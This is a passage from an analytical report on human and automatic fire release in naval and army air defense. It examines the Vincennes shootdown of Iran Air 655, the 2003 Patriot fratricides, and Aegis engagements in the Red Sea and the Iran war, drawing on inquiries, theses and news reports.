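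| 9:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells Less that it intends to fire at 20 miles; an officer calls out "possible COMAIR" |
| 9:52 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds his fire |
| 9:53:45 | 15 miles, above 11,000 feet | Rogers has received correct heights up to this point |
| 9:54:05 | About 12 miles, 12,400 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 9:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile leaves, and the second follows a second later |
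| 9:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hits, and the second follows a second later |

Orders for the region required ships to apply the label "unknown assumed enemy" to every track that originated in Iran, including airliners, regardless of what the aircraft had done.

The F-14 report came from a mistake with the IFF equipment. To query an aircraft, the identification supervisor placed a gate over it, and the equipment accepted replies only from distances within that gate. The gate did not move with the aircraft, and the supervisor left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds while Flight 655 flew away. Radio signals were traveling unusually far through the air near the sea that morning, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. The supervisor saw a Mode II reply with code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced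 it over the internal circuit. Another operator then tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen.

The crew consulted a list of airline flights. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, a sailor failed to find the flight, partly because the room was dark, the schedule involved a change of time zone, and the aircraft was late. An officer called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, directly to Rogers and his air adviser. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

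The Naval History and Heritage Command counts ten radio warnings, seven on the military distress frequency and three on the civil one. None was on the air traffic control frequencies that the pilot was using. Like other American ships in the Gulf, Vincennes had only one radio for the civil band, and changing its preset frequencies could take an hour. Several warnings were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14", so even if the pilot heard them, he might not have realized they were meant for him. The crew treated his silence as evidence that the aircraft was hostile.

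Less had agreed to the shot on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Rogers still waited when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had picked up no radar signals from it that would confirm it was a fighter. At the aircraft's speed, waiting gave him about 80 more seconds. He did not use that time to check its altitude himself, because his attention and his display were on the gunboats. He also thought he could not wait much longer, because his missiles became less effective inside 10 miles and he feared the aircraft might carry a Maverick, a missile with a range of up to 13 miles.

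In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain turned the firing key, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The coordinator used every gap on the circuit to repeat that it was getting closer, and was shouting by the end.

### What the tapes recorded and what the crew reported

| | Ship's tapes | Crew's reports and recollections |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily to 13,500 feet | Descending; several people remembered about 7,800 feet |
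| Speed | 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| IFF | Civil Mode III, code 6760, throughout | Military Mode II, code 1100; some also remembered the civil code as 6675 |
| Route | Inside the airway, about 3 miles from its center | Turning toward Montgomery into an attack position |

The aircraft did pass through 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that it did so 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell toward the sea. At least one operator had apparently mistaken a height seen after the impact for one seen before it.

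The Pentagon's first public account largely repeated the crew's version. Admiral Crowe said the aircraft was diving, outside its air corridor and flying at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The investigation contradicted all three statements.

Fogarty brought in Navy medical experts to explain how several people could report a descent while their consoles showed a climb. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator became convinced that an F-14 was attacking and unconsciously distorted the data to fit. Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners may have mistaken the numbers for altitude. Neither explains why nobody checked. Rogers's air adviser had the correct altitude on his console,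 but told investigators he had no reason to doubt people he had worked with.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe wrote in his endorsement that this one piece of information was unlikely to have settled the issue. He also thought the false F-14 label had made little difference, since the track would otherwise have stayed "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If Crowe was right, the order to label everything from Iran as an assumed enemy did more harm than the mistake with the IFF gate.

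### A true report about the wrong aircraft

Rogers later gave a different explanation for the reported descent. When the radar first detected Flight 655, Vincennes gave it track number 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft under the number 4131. Aegis matched the two tracks to one aircraft and switched it to 4131, which freed 4474 for another track.

*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, reconstructs what happened next from interviews with Rogers. An American destroyer gave the number 4474 to an A-6, a Navy attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track to Vincennes over the datalink. Rogers, who did not know that the number had changed, asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in 4474 instead of selecting the approaching aircraft on the screen. The computer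 correctly displayed the A-6, which was descending at about 450 knots, and the operator reported the descent and speed to Rogers. The console had not alerted the crew to the change in number.

The evidence for this is not conclusive, though the Naval History and Heritage Command presents it as established fact. The tapes confirm that the number changed and that another aircraft later carried the old number. They also show that one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds at around 9:52, when it was 110 miles away at 11,900 feet and flying at 448 knots, very close to the speed the crew remembered for Flight 655. Fogarty concluded that no track-number crossover problem had occurred on the datalink, because no two objects had carried the same number at the same time. This doesn't rule out Rogers's version, in which the two aircraft had the number one after the other.

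Timing is a more serious problem. According to the investigation's timeline, the second track 4474 disappeared from the ship's system 40 seconds after the operator selected it. That would be before 9:53:45, when, by Fogarty's account, Rogers was still receiving correct altitudes. The mix-up could well have started the belief that the aircraft was descending, since one operator remembered announcing a drop in altitude when it was between 25 and 20 miles away. But it is a poor explanation for the shouted reports in the final 20 seconds.

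Dotterway calculated the correlation between height and range from the recorded positions. It was only −0.29 with track 4474 included, but −0.997 without it, an almost perfectly steady climb. This shows that track 4474 was a different aircraft, which its number and position already made clear, but it can't show which report Rogers heard.

### The aircraft that took off next

The investigation does not support Scharre's statement in *Army of None* that an F-14 took off close behind the airliner. The next aircraft to leave Bandar Abbas was a C-130, a four-engined military transport, about seven minutes after Flight 655. Vincennes's radar detected the C-130 only after the cruiser had launched its missiles. Iranian F-4 fighters were in the area about half an hour later.

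There is also no good evidence for the later rumor that a fighter was hidden next to the airliner. The radar operator on Vincennes looked at the raw signal and judged it to be a single aircraft. An F-14 did take off at about 9:47, but it was an American plane from the carrier USS Forrestal in the Gulf of Oman.

In judging the crew, it matters that they attributed a signal from an aircraft that was probably still on the ground to the airliner, the only aircraft approaching them. If a real F-14 had been in the air a minute behind the airliner, they would have confused two aircraft flying the same way.

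### Five human actions in seventeen seconds

The released version of the investigation does not name the engagement setting, but the recorded button presses show that Vincennes fired under human release. After Rogers turned the key at 9:54:05, the anti-air warfare coordinator pressed the button for the Standard Missile. The missile system supervisor then requested an illuminator, asked the coordinator to confirm the order aloud, and pressed "firing authorize" at 9:54:19. The first missile left three seconds later. It probably would not have launched if any of the three men had stopped.

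The computer may have done little of the preparation. Before Rogers turned the key, it repeatedly prompted the coordinator to select a weapon. The coordinator, who had not finished qualifying for the position, pressed "engage" four times instead. The missile system supervisor asked for an illuminator more than 20 times without success because the coordinator had not completed the authorization. This suggests the system was in manual or Semi-Auto rather than Auto SM, though the public descriptions of those settings are not detailed enough, and too recent, to be sure.

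Neither of the ship's two Phalanx guns fired. One was in its automatic air-defense mode but had a "hold fire" command in place, and the other was out of order.

### Whether a doctrine statement would have held fire

Scharre argues that Aegis would not have fired on the airliner by itself if the crew had written its doctrine statements well. Fogarty's view that Rogers might have held fire if he had relied only on the computer's data seems to support this. But a captain looking at that data could have noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked why, whereas a doctrine statement compares the track only with the conditions the crew thought to include.

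The two invented statements from the earlier example give opposite results for Flight 655. Statement B, for cruise missiles, fires only at tracks below 1,000 feet that are faster than 450 knots. Flight 655 climbed past 1,000 feet almost immediately and never reached that speed, so Statement B would not have fired on it, however the track was labeled.

In the example, Statement A, which covers aircraft, only prepares a missile. Suppose the captain had instead put it on Auto-Special with the key on green. The airliner came within the statement's 40-mile limit at 9:49 and from then on met every condition except identity. If the crew had then labeled it hostile on hearing the F-14 report, the ship would have fired at about 9:50, with the aircraft 34 miles away, four minutes before Rogers did and before anyone had suggested a commercial flight.

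A more careful statement could have used other evidence, but each addition would have had a price:

- Speed would hardly have helped. Iranian F-14s on patrol flew at 350 to 400 knots, and the airliner was doing about 380.
- The statement could have excluded tracks that answered with a civil IFF code. This would have saved Flight 655, but Iranian military aircraft used civil codes too, so an attacker could have escaped the rule by sending one.
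- It could have excluded the airways. In the Gulf these covered at least half of the navigable water, and military aircraft sometimes followed them.

A captain who wanted automatic fire only against missiles could easily have accepted these exclusions, but they might also have protected an attacking F-14. Scharre's claim is therefore sound for a narrow rule against missiles, but doubtful for a rule broad enough to stop the F-14 attack that Rogers thought he was facing. The claim also assumes that the crew would have written a good rule, though the same officers were under an order to treat every track from Iran as an assumed enemy.

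As with the four invented tracks, the outcome depends on the identity that people assign. A rule that ignored identity would have avoided the crew's mistake, but it would have had to tell airliners from attackers by their movements alone.

A rule's behavior is also hard to predict from a summary. Two alert statements were active that day, one for inbound air tracks at 45 to 55 miles and one for those at 15 to 30 miles. As the investigation describes them, both should have matched Flight 655, which appeared at 47 miles and flew through the second band. Yet the tapes show that no target triggered an alert. The published summaries may omit some conditions, or the statements may not have worked as intended.

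### Displays, training and research on stress

Most of the proposed reforms were meant to help people notice a contradiction sooner. Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and find a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and thought the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest. General Crist ordered a correction to the guidance that labeled all tracks from Iran as assumed enemies.

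For training, Fogarty proposed mixing simulated airliners with simulated attackers. In live missile exercises, some target drones would fly like commercial aircraft and transmit civilian identification codes, so that crews would practice holding fire as well as shooting. The investigation closed too early for its findings to cover which of these recommendations the fleet adopted. The Navy also could not rely on them to guarantee that ships would identify aircraft correctly, and in 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at friendly jets.

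The Navy did follow the advice to study stress, and in 1990 it began a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which tested training methods and displays in simulated combat information centers. In one experiment, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty taught teams to change how they coordinated as the workload rose, for example by passing on information before anyone asked for it. The trained teams performed better than they had before and better than a control group. But more unrequested information would not have been enough on Vincennes, because the tactical information coordinator was already volunteering reports at every opportunity, and they were wrong. The crew also needed someone to check those reports against the display.

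In the thesis, Dotterway doubted that stress deserved so much attention and put more weight on the crew's failure to distinguish two aircraft and the lack of any feedback that would have corrected the error. The two explanations lead to different remedies, but they are compatible. Operators are more likely to miss a changed track number during a gunfight, and a tired or frightened operator does less damage if someone else checks the report.

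### Why the memory favors human release

The Navy's fear of repeating the Vincennes disaster is one reason captains leave automatic fire off, even though human error led to the shooting. The crew misidentified the airliner and misreported its height, and the captain ordered the shot, while the radar measured the aircraft's flight correctly.

The ship's reputation may partly explain why the shootdown is easy to remember as a failure of the machine. Other crews called Vincennes a "robo-cruiser", both for its technology and for the aggressive way Rogers handled it, and people were shocked that the world's most advanced air-defense ship had destroyed an airliner.

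The disaster showed how badly wrong a crew's picture of the sky can be, and automatic release would have acted on the same labels with fewer chances to correct them. Human release allowed an officer to say "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft) and Rogers to wait when the aircraft was 20 miles away. Either the warning or the delay might have saved the aircraft if someone had then read its altitude from a console.

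The crew of USS Sides, a less capable ship, came closer to identifying the aircraft correctly. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, pointed a missile radar at the aircraft, saw no reaction, and noted that it was climbing. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he concluded that it was an airliner but did not tell Vincennes, because he assumed that Aegis gave Rogers a better picture. In Fogarty's account, however, Carlson judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships, and turned his attention to another track. Two of his sailors recognized the aircraft as a regular passenger flight and remembered reporting it, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing them.

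*Army of None* opens with a case in which human judgment worked. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of five American nuclear missiles. He doubted it and asked the operators of ground radars, which did not depend on the warning system, whether they could see anything. They could not, and Petrov reported a false alarm. Rogers had two independent sources, the altitude readout and USS Sides, but relied on spoken reports from people who already believed the aircraft was an F-14.

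Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and recommended no discipline. The Navy gave Rogers the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour. Some officers blamed him for taking the ship into the gunfight. If he had stayed out of it, he would have had more attention for the air picture and less reason to connect an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas with an attack, whether his missiles were set to automatic or manual.

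## Patriot in Iraq, 2003: automation that crews trusted

During the 2003 invasion, US Army crews in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft because they believed a computer that was wrong. The Vincennes crew had made the opposite mistake 15 years earlier, when their beliefs contradicted the computer's correct data. The Army crews were operating Patriot, a land-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Their assigned job was to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, but they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars.

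### A mode built for nuclear war

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, a person has to approve each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets its criteria unless someone stops it. Crews can choose the mode separately for each kind of threat.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), he writes that one of the manufacturer's engineers told him the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost any risk of error was tolerable there, but Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft fly and tracks are harder to identify. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which an operator can influence what the computer does.

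The Army at first told Patriot crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles left too little time for people to work through each engagement. Hawley heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft in that war, but the Army came out of it confident in the automatic mode.

### The Tornado: a shot the crew approved

Early on March 23, 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent, at about 17,900 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry.

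Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered the many such missiles available worldwide, not just the threat known to exist in Iraq. A descending aircraft could meet them if it did not answer IFF. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. *Army of None* concludes from this that the battery could not have seen a reply even if the transponder had worked. But the British board found that the battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted mode, was working and that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot.

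The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew was cut off from headquarters, not that the system fired automatically. A 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. She asked other units by radio whether they could see the missile. None could, though their radars may have been badly placed to detect it, and the crew fired.

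The sources disagree about how long the crew had. The British board put it at about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The board's figure is probably better, because the board had statements from American witnesses and the Tornado's data recorder, whereas Hawley mentions the time in passing, to illustrate how fast crews must decide about ballistic missiles. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the missile had been real, it could have destroyed the radar or killed the crew while they waited.

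The British summary does not name the mode, but the crew weighed the shot for up to a minute and then launched, so this was human release. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, and disciplined nobody. The same battery shot down a real ballistic missile the next night. By the end of the war it had made 45% of all successful ballistic missile engagements, so the crew was not generally bad at its job.

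### The F/A-18: an order to get ready

The Army responded by ordering crews to use the semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles. It also had them keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could track targets but not fire. Batteries could stay on automatic against ballistic missiles.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot unit picked up a false ballistic missile track. Hawley attributes the track to electromagnetic interference. Scharre adds that the batteries were strung out along the road to Baghdad instead of spread over an area, which may have caused their radars to interfere with one another.

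According to Hawley, the tactical director at battalion headquarters then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director wanted only to prepare for a shot, and either did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were set to engage ballistic missiles automatically. The first launcher to become ready fired two missiles. They flew to where the target should have been, switched on their seekers and found White's jet nearby. His IFF was working, and Patriot's radar was correctly displaying him as an aircraft. He saw the missiles and tried to evade them, but they killed him.

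Central Command's public summary gives a different account. As reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet itself for a missile, grew more confident because they agreed, and the center ordered two launches. If so, a person did order the shot. But the summary does not explain how a jet could look like a ballistic missile, and "ordered a launch" may describe only the effect of the director's words. Hawley, whose team read the classified inquiry documents, is the more reliable source on the settings. The units may still have agreed, but their agreement would have been poor confirmation if interference between radars had put the same false missile on several screens.

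The crews had seen false tracks before. A CBS reporter who spent time with Patriot units, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, described false ballistic missiles appearing on their screens. A technician from Raytheon, the manufacturer, once burst into a command post shouting "Don't shoot!"

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado judged a particular track and approved the shot. In White's case, someone changed the state of the launchers, and the system then fired in automatic mode. An Aegis ship with Auto-Special active and the Fire Inhibit Switch on red is in much the same state as that Patriot battery before the change. The sailors at Dahlgren knew what turning the key would do, but a tactical action officer who turned it only to be ready, forgetting which statements were active, could make the same mistake as the tactical director. The standby setting and the key are safeguards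 only if the person who releases them remembers that the system may then fire automatically.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation relied on hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command took no disciplinary action.

### "Unwarranted and uncritical trust"

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defense center, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people and watched crews train. Hawley's 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal, *Not by widgets alone*, sets out the team's two main findings.

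Patriot's designers had automated whatever they could and left the operators to catch the errors, without checking whether people could do that. The crews also relied on the machine too much. Hawley calls this "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", in which the operators nominally keep control but in effect hand it to the computer.

The Army had taught Patriot crews to trust the automation. Its own investigators described a culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and "trusting the system without question." Prewar tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Training consisted largely of drills with known answers, which can make a crew fast without giving it any practice in questioning what the screen shows.

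American Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft in two of their eleven engagements, or 18%. Scharre gives 25% because he also counts an incident in which an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar, but that was the pilot's error and is weak evidence of how Patriot crews used their automation. Hawley had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, so he has a stake in the diagnosis, but the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, separately reached much the same conclusion.

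Hawley's team recommended redesigning the automation to give operators effective control, and raising crews' expertise. The Defense Science Board (2005) also called for more oversight by operators, better sharing of the air picture, and training that included surprises. It recommended repairing Mode 4 IFF, which had performed very poorly. The commander-in-chief of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the British inquiry, also recommended an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

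As an immediate remedy after White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this impractical against ballistic missiles, because there is often no time to ask. Patriot did not fire again during the campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

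The Army later added a feature called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator's explicit consent to each engagement. It also concluded that two people in a van were no longer enough, and tested a larger command post modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. During that test, in 2006, crews again shot at simulated friendly aircraft. Hawley was still reporting such errors in 2017, especially when a test departed from its script. By then trainees were learning to question the computer's classifications, but the Army had not made training much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became experts.

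### Army and Navy practice compared

Scharre contrasts Patriot with Aegis. The table lists the main differences between Army practice in 2003 and the Navy practice that Galluch described.

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | Designers and testers, years earlier | The ship's own officers and senior sailors |
| How far crews can tailor them | A few modes, set by type of threat | Detailed conditions for each threat and region |
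| Who may activate them | Operators at the consoles | The captain, or a tactical action officer with written authority |
| Daily practice | Mostly watching quiet screens | Regular use at sea among real traffic |

The Tornado shootdown is good evidence for letting crews tailor the rules. The British board thought the criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles should have been much tighter and based on the threat from Iraq, which is the kind of change an Aegis crew makes before a deployment. But local rules can be worse than general ones. The order to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" was tailored to the Persian Gulf, and it contributed to the deaths of 290 people.

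Hawley told Scharre that Patriot crews trained in a "sham environment" that let the Army overestimate them. The Army judged commanders by how many trained crews they had ready, so a commander who made training harder risked having too few. Even on deployment, Patriot crews mostly monitored their screens, while Aegis crews track real aircraft every day and find out when they have mislabeled one.

Hawley also credits fear of another Vincennes. He said Navy leaders in the Aegis community were "absolutely paranoid" about one, and that the Navy had spent a lot of money learning how to avoid it. This fits Galluch's habit of sailing with no weapons statements active. A lack of such fear may also help explain the Army's behavior, since before 2003 its leaders had seen an apparent triumph and some near misses with Patriot, but no disaster. Still, Hawley was an Army researcher viewing the Navy from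 outside, and he was frustrated with his own service, which he called "too sloppy an organization" for systems like Patriot.

### How far the comparison holds

An Aegis captain can leave Auto-Special off until a fight seems likely, but a Patriot battery that expects ballistic missiles may need automatic fire for weeks. Hawley himself supports automatic fire against large missile attacks and warns that operators who trust the system too little can also fail. The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none did damage.

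American units fired on ten tracks that they took for ballistic missiles, and nine were real. The only track they are publicly known to have fired on as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The hostile share in the break-even rule was therefore 90% for ballistic missiles and zero for anti-radiation missiles, though the zero rests on a single shot. The 90% is too high as a guide to automatic fire, because it leaves out the false missiles that crews saw but did not shoot at. The need for speed against ballistic missiles does not excuse the Tornado shooting, because by the British figure the Patriot crew had about as long as Gloucester's crew took to identify a Silkworm and fire.

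The officers' difference in experience makes it hard to tell how much the Navy's methods contribute. Galluch was a veteran when he took command of a destroyer, while the lieutenant had almost no experience, so an Aegis captain might well have done better even under Patriot's rules. The Army had up to 40 American fire units in the field and could hardly have put such an experienced officer at every console. Seniority doesn't guarantee better decisions, either. Captain Rogers of Vincennes was senior and had a better-equipped ship, but he relied on his crew's reports much as the lieutenant relied on her screen.

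The Navy's good record is the weakest part of the comparison. Scharre wrote in 2018 that nothing like Vincennes had happened in nearly thirty years, but in December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets. The record also came mostly from peacetime. In Iraq, about 60 Patriot units from five countries operated under 41,000 coalition flights in 30 days. The Defense Science Board noted that this created millions of chances for a battery to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could kill someone. It also found that Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar planes were far from reliably sharing what they saw, which discipline aboard one ship cannot fix. Scharre himself doubted that the Navy's peacetime safety would carry over to war. Testing that would take a long campaign in which Aegis crews fired often with their own jets overhead.

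## Aegis ships under attack, 2023 to 2026: the Red Sea and the Iran war

In October 2023, the Houthis in Yemen started firing drones and missiles at ships in the Red Sea. American destroyers shot many of them down, at times almost daily and with carrier jets in the same airspace. In *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships* (Ziezulewicz, 2025), the retired surface warfare officer Bradley Martin estimated that the first year of these attacks brought far more engagements than the Navy's previous 50 years. Aegis crews also helped defend Israel against Iranian missiles in June 2025, and fought in the American and Israeli war with Iran from late February 2026.

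### USS Carney's 51 engagements

The destroyer USS Carney left Florida in September 2023, and its crew expected a routine deployment. On the afternoon of October 19, sailors in their quarters heard an order to clear the weather decks, which are open to the air, and then heard missiles launching. *USS Carney* (Rooney, 2024), an account published by the Navy, reports that the crew shot down 15 drones and four land-attack cruise missiles over ten hours. The Navy called the engagement the most intense combat for one of its warships since the Second World War.

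That is an average of one target every 32 minutes. The Navy has not published the arrival times, so several may have arrived together. The four cruise missiles were land-attack missiles and may not have been heading for Carney. In that case, a late shot would have endangered somebody else, and the crew did not have to shoot the missiles down quickly to protect their own ship.

Carney shot down another 14 drones on December 16, according to Task & Purpose's *Sailors on USS Carney recall tense night of combat*. By the time the ship came home in May 2024, its crew had fought 51 engagements.

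Some of the weapons were anti-ship ballistic missiles, which nobody had used in combat before. They climb high and come down on the ship much faster than a cruise missile. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), the ship's captain, Commander Jeremy Robertson, said the crew had to detect the missile, work out whether it was coming toward them and was in the "envelope" that their weapons could reach, and make sure that nobody was on deck, where a launch could injure them. He said this took from nine to 20 seconds "from start to finish." All these steps come before a launch, so the figure probably runs from detection to firing.

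The check for people on deck matters to the choice of setting because none of the conditions Montgomery lists for doctrine statements covers it. A captain who activates Auto-Special therefore has to clear the decks first and keep them clear. Robertson also said he needed complete confidence in his tactical action officers. He had presumably given them authority to fire, since no captain can stay in the combat information center for months.

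### The missile that came within a mile of USS Gravely

On January 30, 2024, a Houthi cruise missile came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun destroyed it. Until then, American destroyers had intercepted such missiles at eight miles or more, according to a CNN report quoted in TWZ's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. If the missile flew at Mach 0.9, it was about six seconds away at one nautical mile, compared with roughly 45 seconds at eight miles.

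The Navy has not explained why the longer-range weapons did not stop the missile. In Navy Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024), a senior defense official confirmed the close call but declined to comment on why the crew needed the Phalanx gun. Jan van Tol, a retired Navy captain, suggested to the newspaper that the missile may have flown too low for the radar to detect it earlier, and that the crew might have fired the ship's five-inch gun and missed. It was also unclear whether Gravely carried Evolved Sea Sparrow Missiles, which reach much farther than Phalanx, or had fired any. Naval News' opinion article *Close Call in the Red Sea* considers whether the radar failed to detect the missile, but weighs this against the ship's record of about ten successful engagements.

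Gravely's captain, Commander Brian Sánchez, later discussed the engagement in the Sea Control podcast episode *Red Sea Combat with CDR Brian C. Sánchez*. That episode is the most likely place to find a first-hand explanation. The written accounts cited here contain only informed guesses.

In the earlier example, a crew could wait 69 seconds after a Mach 0.9 missile crossed the horizon and still intercept it 3 km away. If the missile that approached Gravely was similar, then the crew had much less warning, or an earlier shot missed, or more than a minute passed without a launch. Automatic release would have helped most if the crew was slow to decide. It would have saved some seconds if the radar detected the missile late, and probably no time if the first interceptor missed.

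It is also not public whether the Phalanx was on automatic or an operator approved the burst. Either way, the gun was ready to fire, unlike the one on USS Stark.

### Off Israel and in the Strait of Hormuz

The destroyer USS Thomas Hudner had a closer call on the night of June 15, 2025, which an anonymous Navy official described in Naval News' *Suicide Drones Closed Within a Mile of U.S. Destroyer Defending Israel* (2026). Several unidentified drones were circling the ship at 7,500 feet when one dropped several thousand feet and accelerated toward it. The crew first made a series of evasive turns to see what the drone would do. Once they judged it hostile, the ship fired an Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile, which hit it less than a mile away. A second drone, following close behind, was by then too near for the ship's missiles. The five-inch gun destroyed it with its third shot, a few hundred feet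 from the ship.

Turning the ship gave the crew better evidence of the drone's intent but left them almost no margin for error. The ship might have fired earlier under an automatic rule, but it could also have fired at the wrong aircraft, since several unidentified ones were circling harmlessly that night.

The 2026 war brought heavier fighting, but the public record of it is thin. The destroyer USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. coordinated air and missile defense for the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln's strike group. Seapower Magazine's *USS Frank E. Petersen Jr. returns to Hawaii from 10-month deployment* (2026), a Navy release, credits the ship with ballistic missile defense but gives no number of intercepts. Hlad (2026), in *After 40 days of combat, Navy destroyer returns home*, writes that the ship warded off "scores of Iranian missiles and drones" but does not specify how many it shot down itself.

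The Navy gave more precise figures for USS Spruance, a destroyer in the same group. Bahtic (2026) reports in *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* that its crew destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles. Carney's crew shot down more in its first ten hours of combat, but that day it faced mostly slow weapons, which are less dangerous to a ship than anti-ship missiles.

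The fiercest publicly described attacks came during a ceasefire. On May 4, Iran sent missiles, drones and small boats against USS Truxtun and USS Mason as they entered the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz. Three days later, it attacked both ships and USS Rafael Peralta as they left. Officials quoted in CBS News' *U.S. strikes 2 Iranian ports as American warships come under fire* called the second attack fiercer and more sustained. Over several hours, the ships fired their five-inch guns and Phalanxes, sailors on deck shot at the boats, and Apache helicopters fired missiles at them. The officials did not say what the Phalanxes were shooting at. US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2026) said that no US assets were hit, but gave no count of the weapons.

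Fighting restarted in July, according to Slayton of Task & Purpose. On September 5, CENTCOM (2026) announced that an aircraft carrier and a destroyer had "successfully evaded" Iranian ballistic missiles. It did not say whether the ships shot the missiles down or jammed them, or whether the missiles missed.

Iran has claimed hits on US warships, but the US military has denied them. After Iranian state media reported attacks on ships near the Strait of Hormuz in June, the US military denied that any warship had been struck (Pitas, *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*, 2026). In September, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have significantly damaged two destroyers, USS Delbert D. Black and USS John Paul Jones, but gave no details of the damage (Naval Today, *Iran says ballistic missiles struck two US Navy destroyers*, 2026). The next day, CENTCOM called the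 claim "completely false" and said that no US Navy warship had been struck (Naval Today, *US denies Iranian claims of strikes on two navy destroyers*, 2026).

Both sides had reasons to distort the facts. The American denial is more credible because serious damage to a destroyer with about 300 people aboard would be hard to hide for long, but the denial covers the war only up to September 10.

### No public word on the settings

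None of the officers and officials quoted in these accounts says which engagement settings the crews used against ballistic missiles or other targets. Robertson would not tell reporters which weapons Carney had fired. In early 2024, Navy Times noted that the Navy and CENTCOM had confirmed only the use of the SM-2.

A practiced crew that expected missiles from Yemen could plausibly have approved a shot within nine seconds, so the ship was not necessarily on Auto-Special. The sailors at Dahlgren fired in less than thirty seconds on Semi-Auto, and Auto SM leaves people even less to do.

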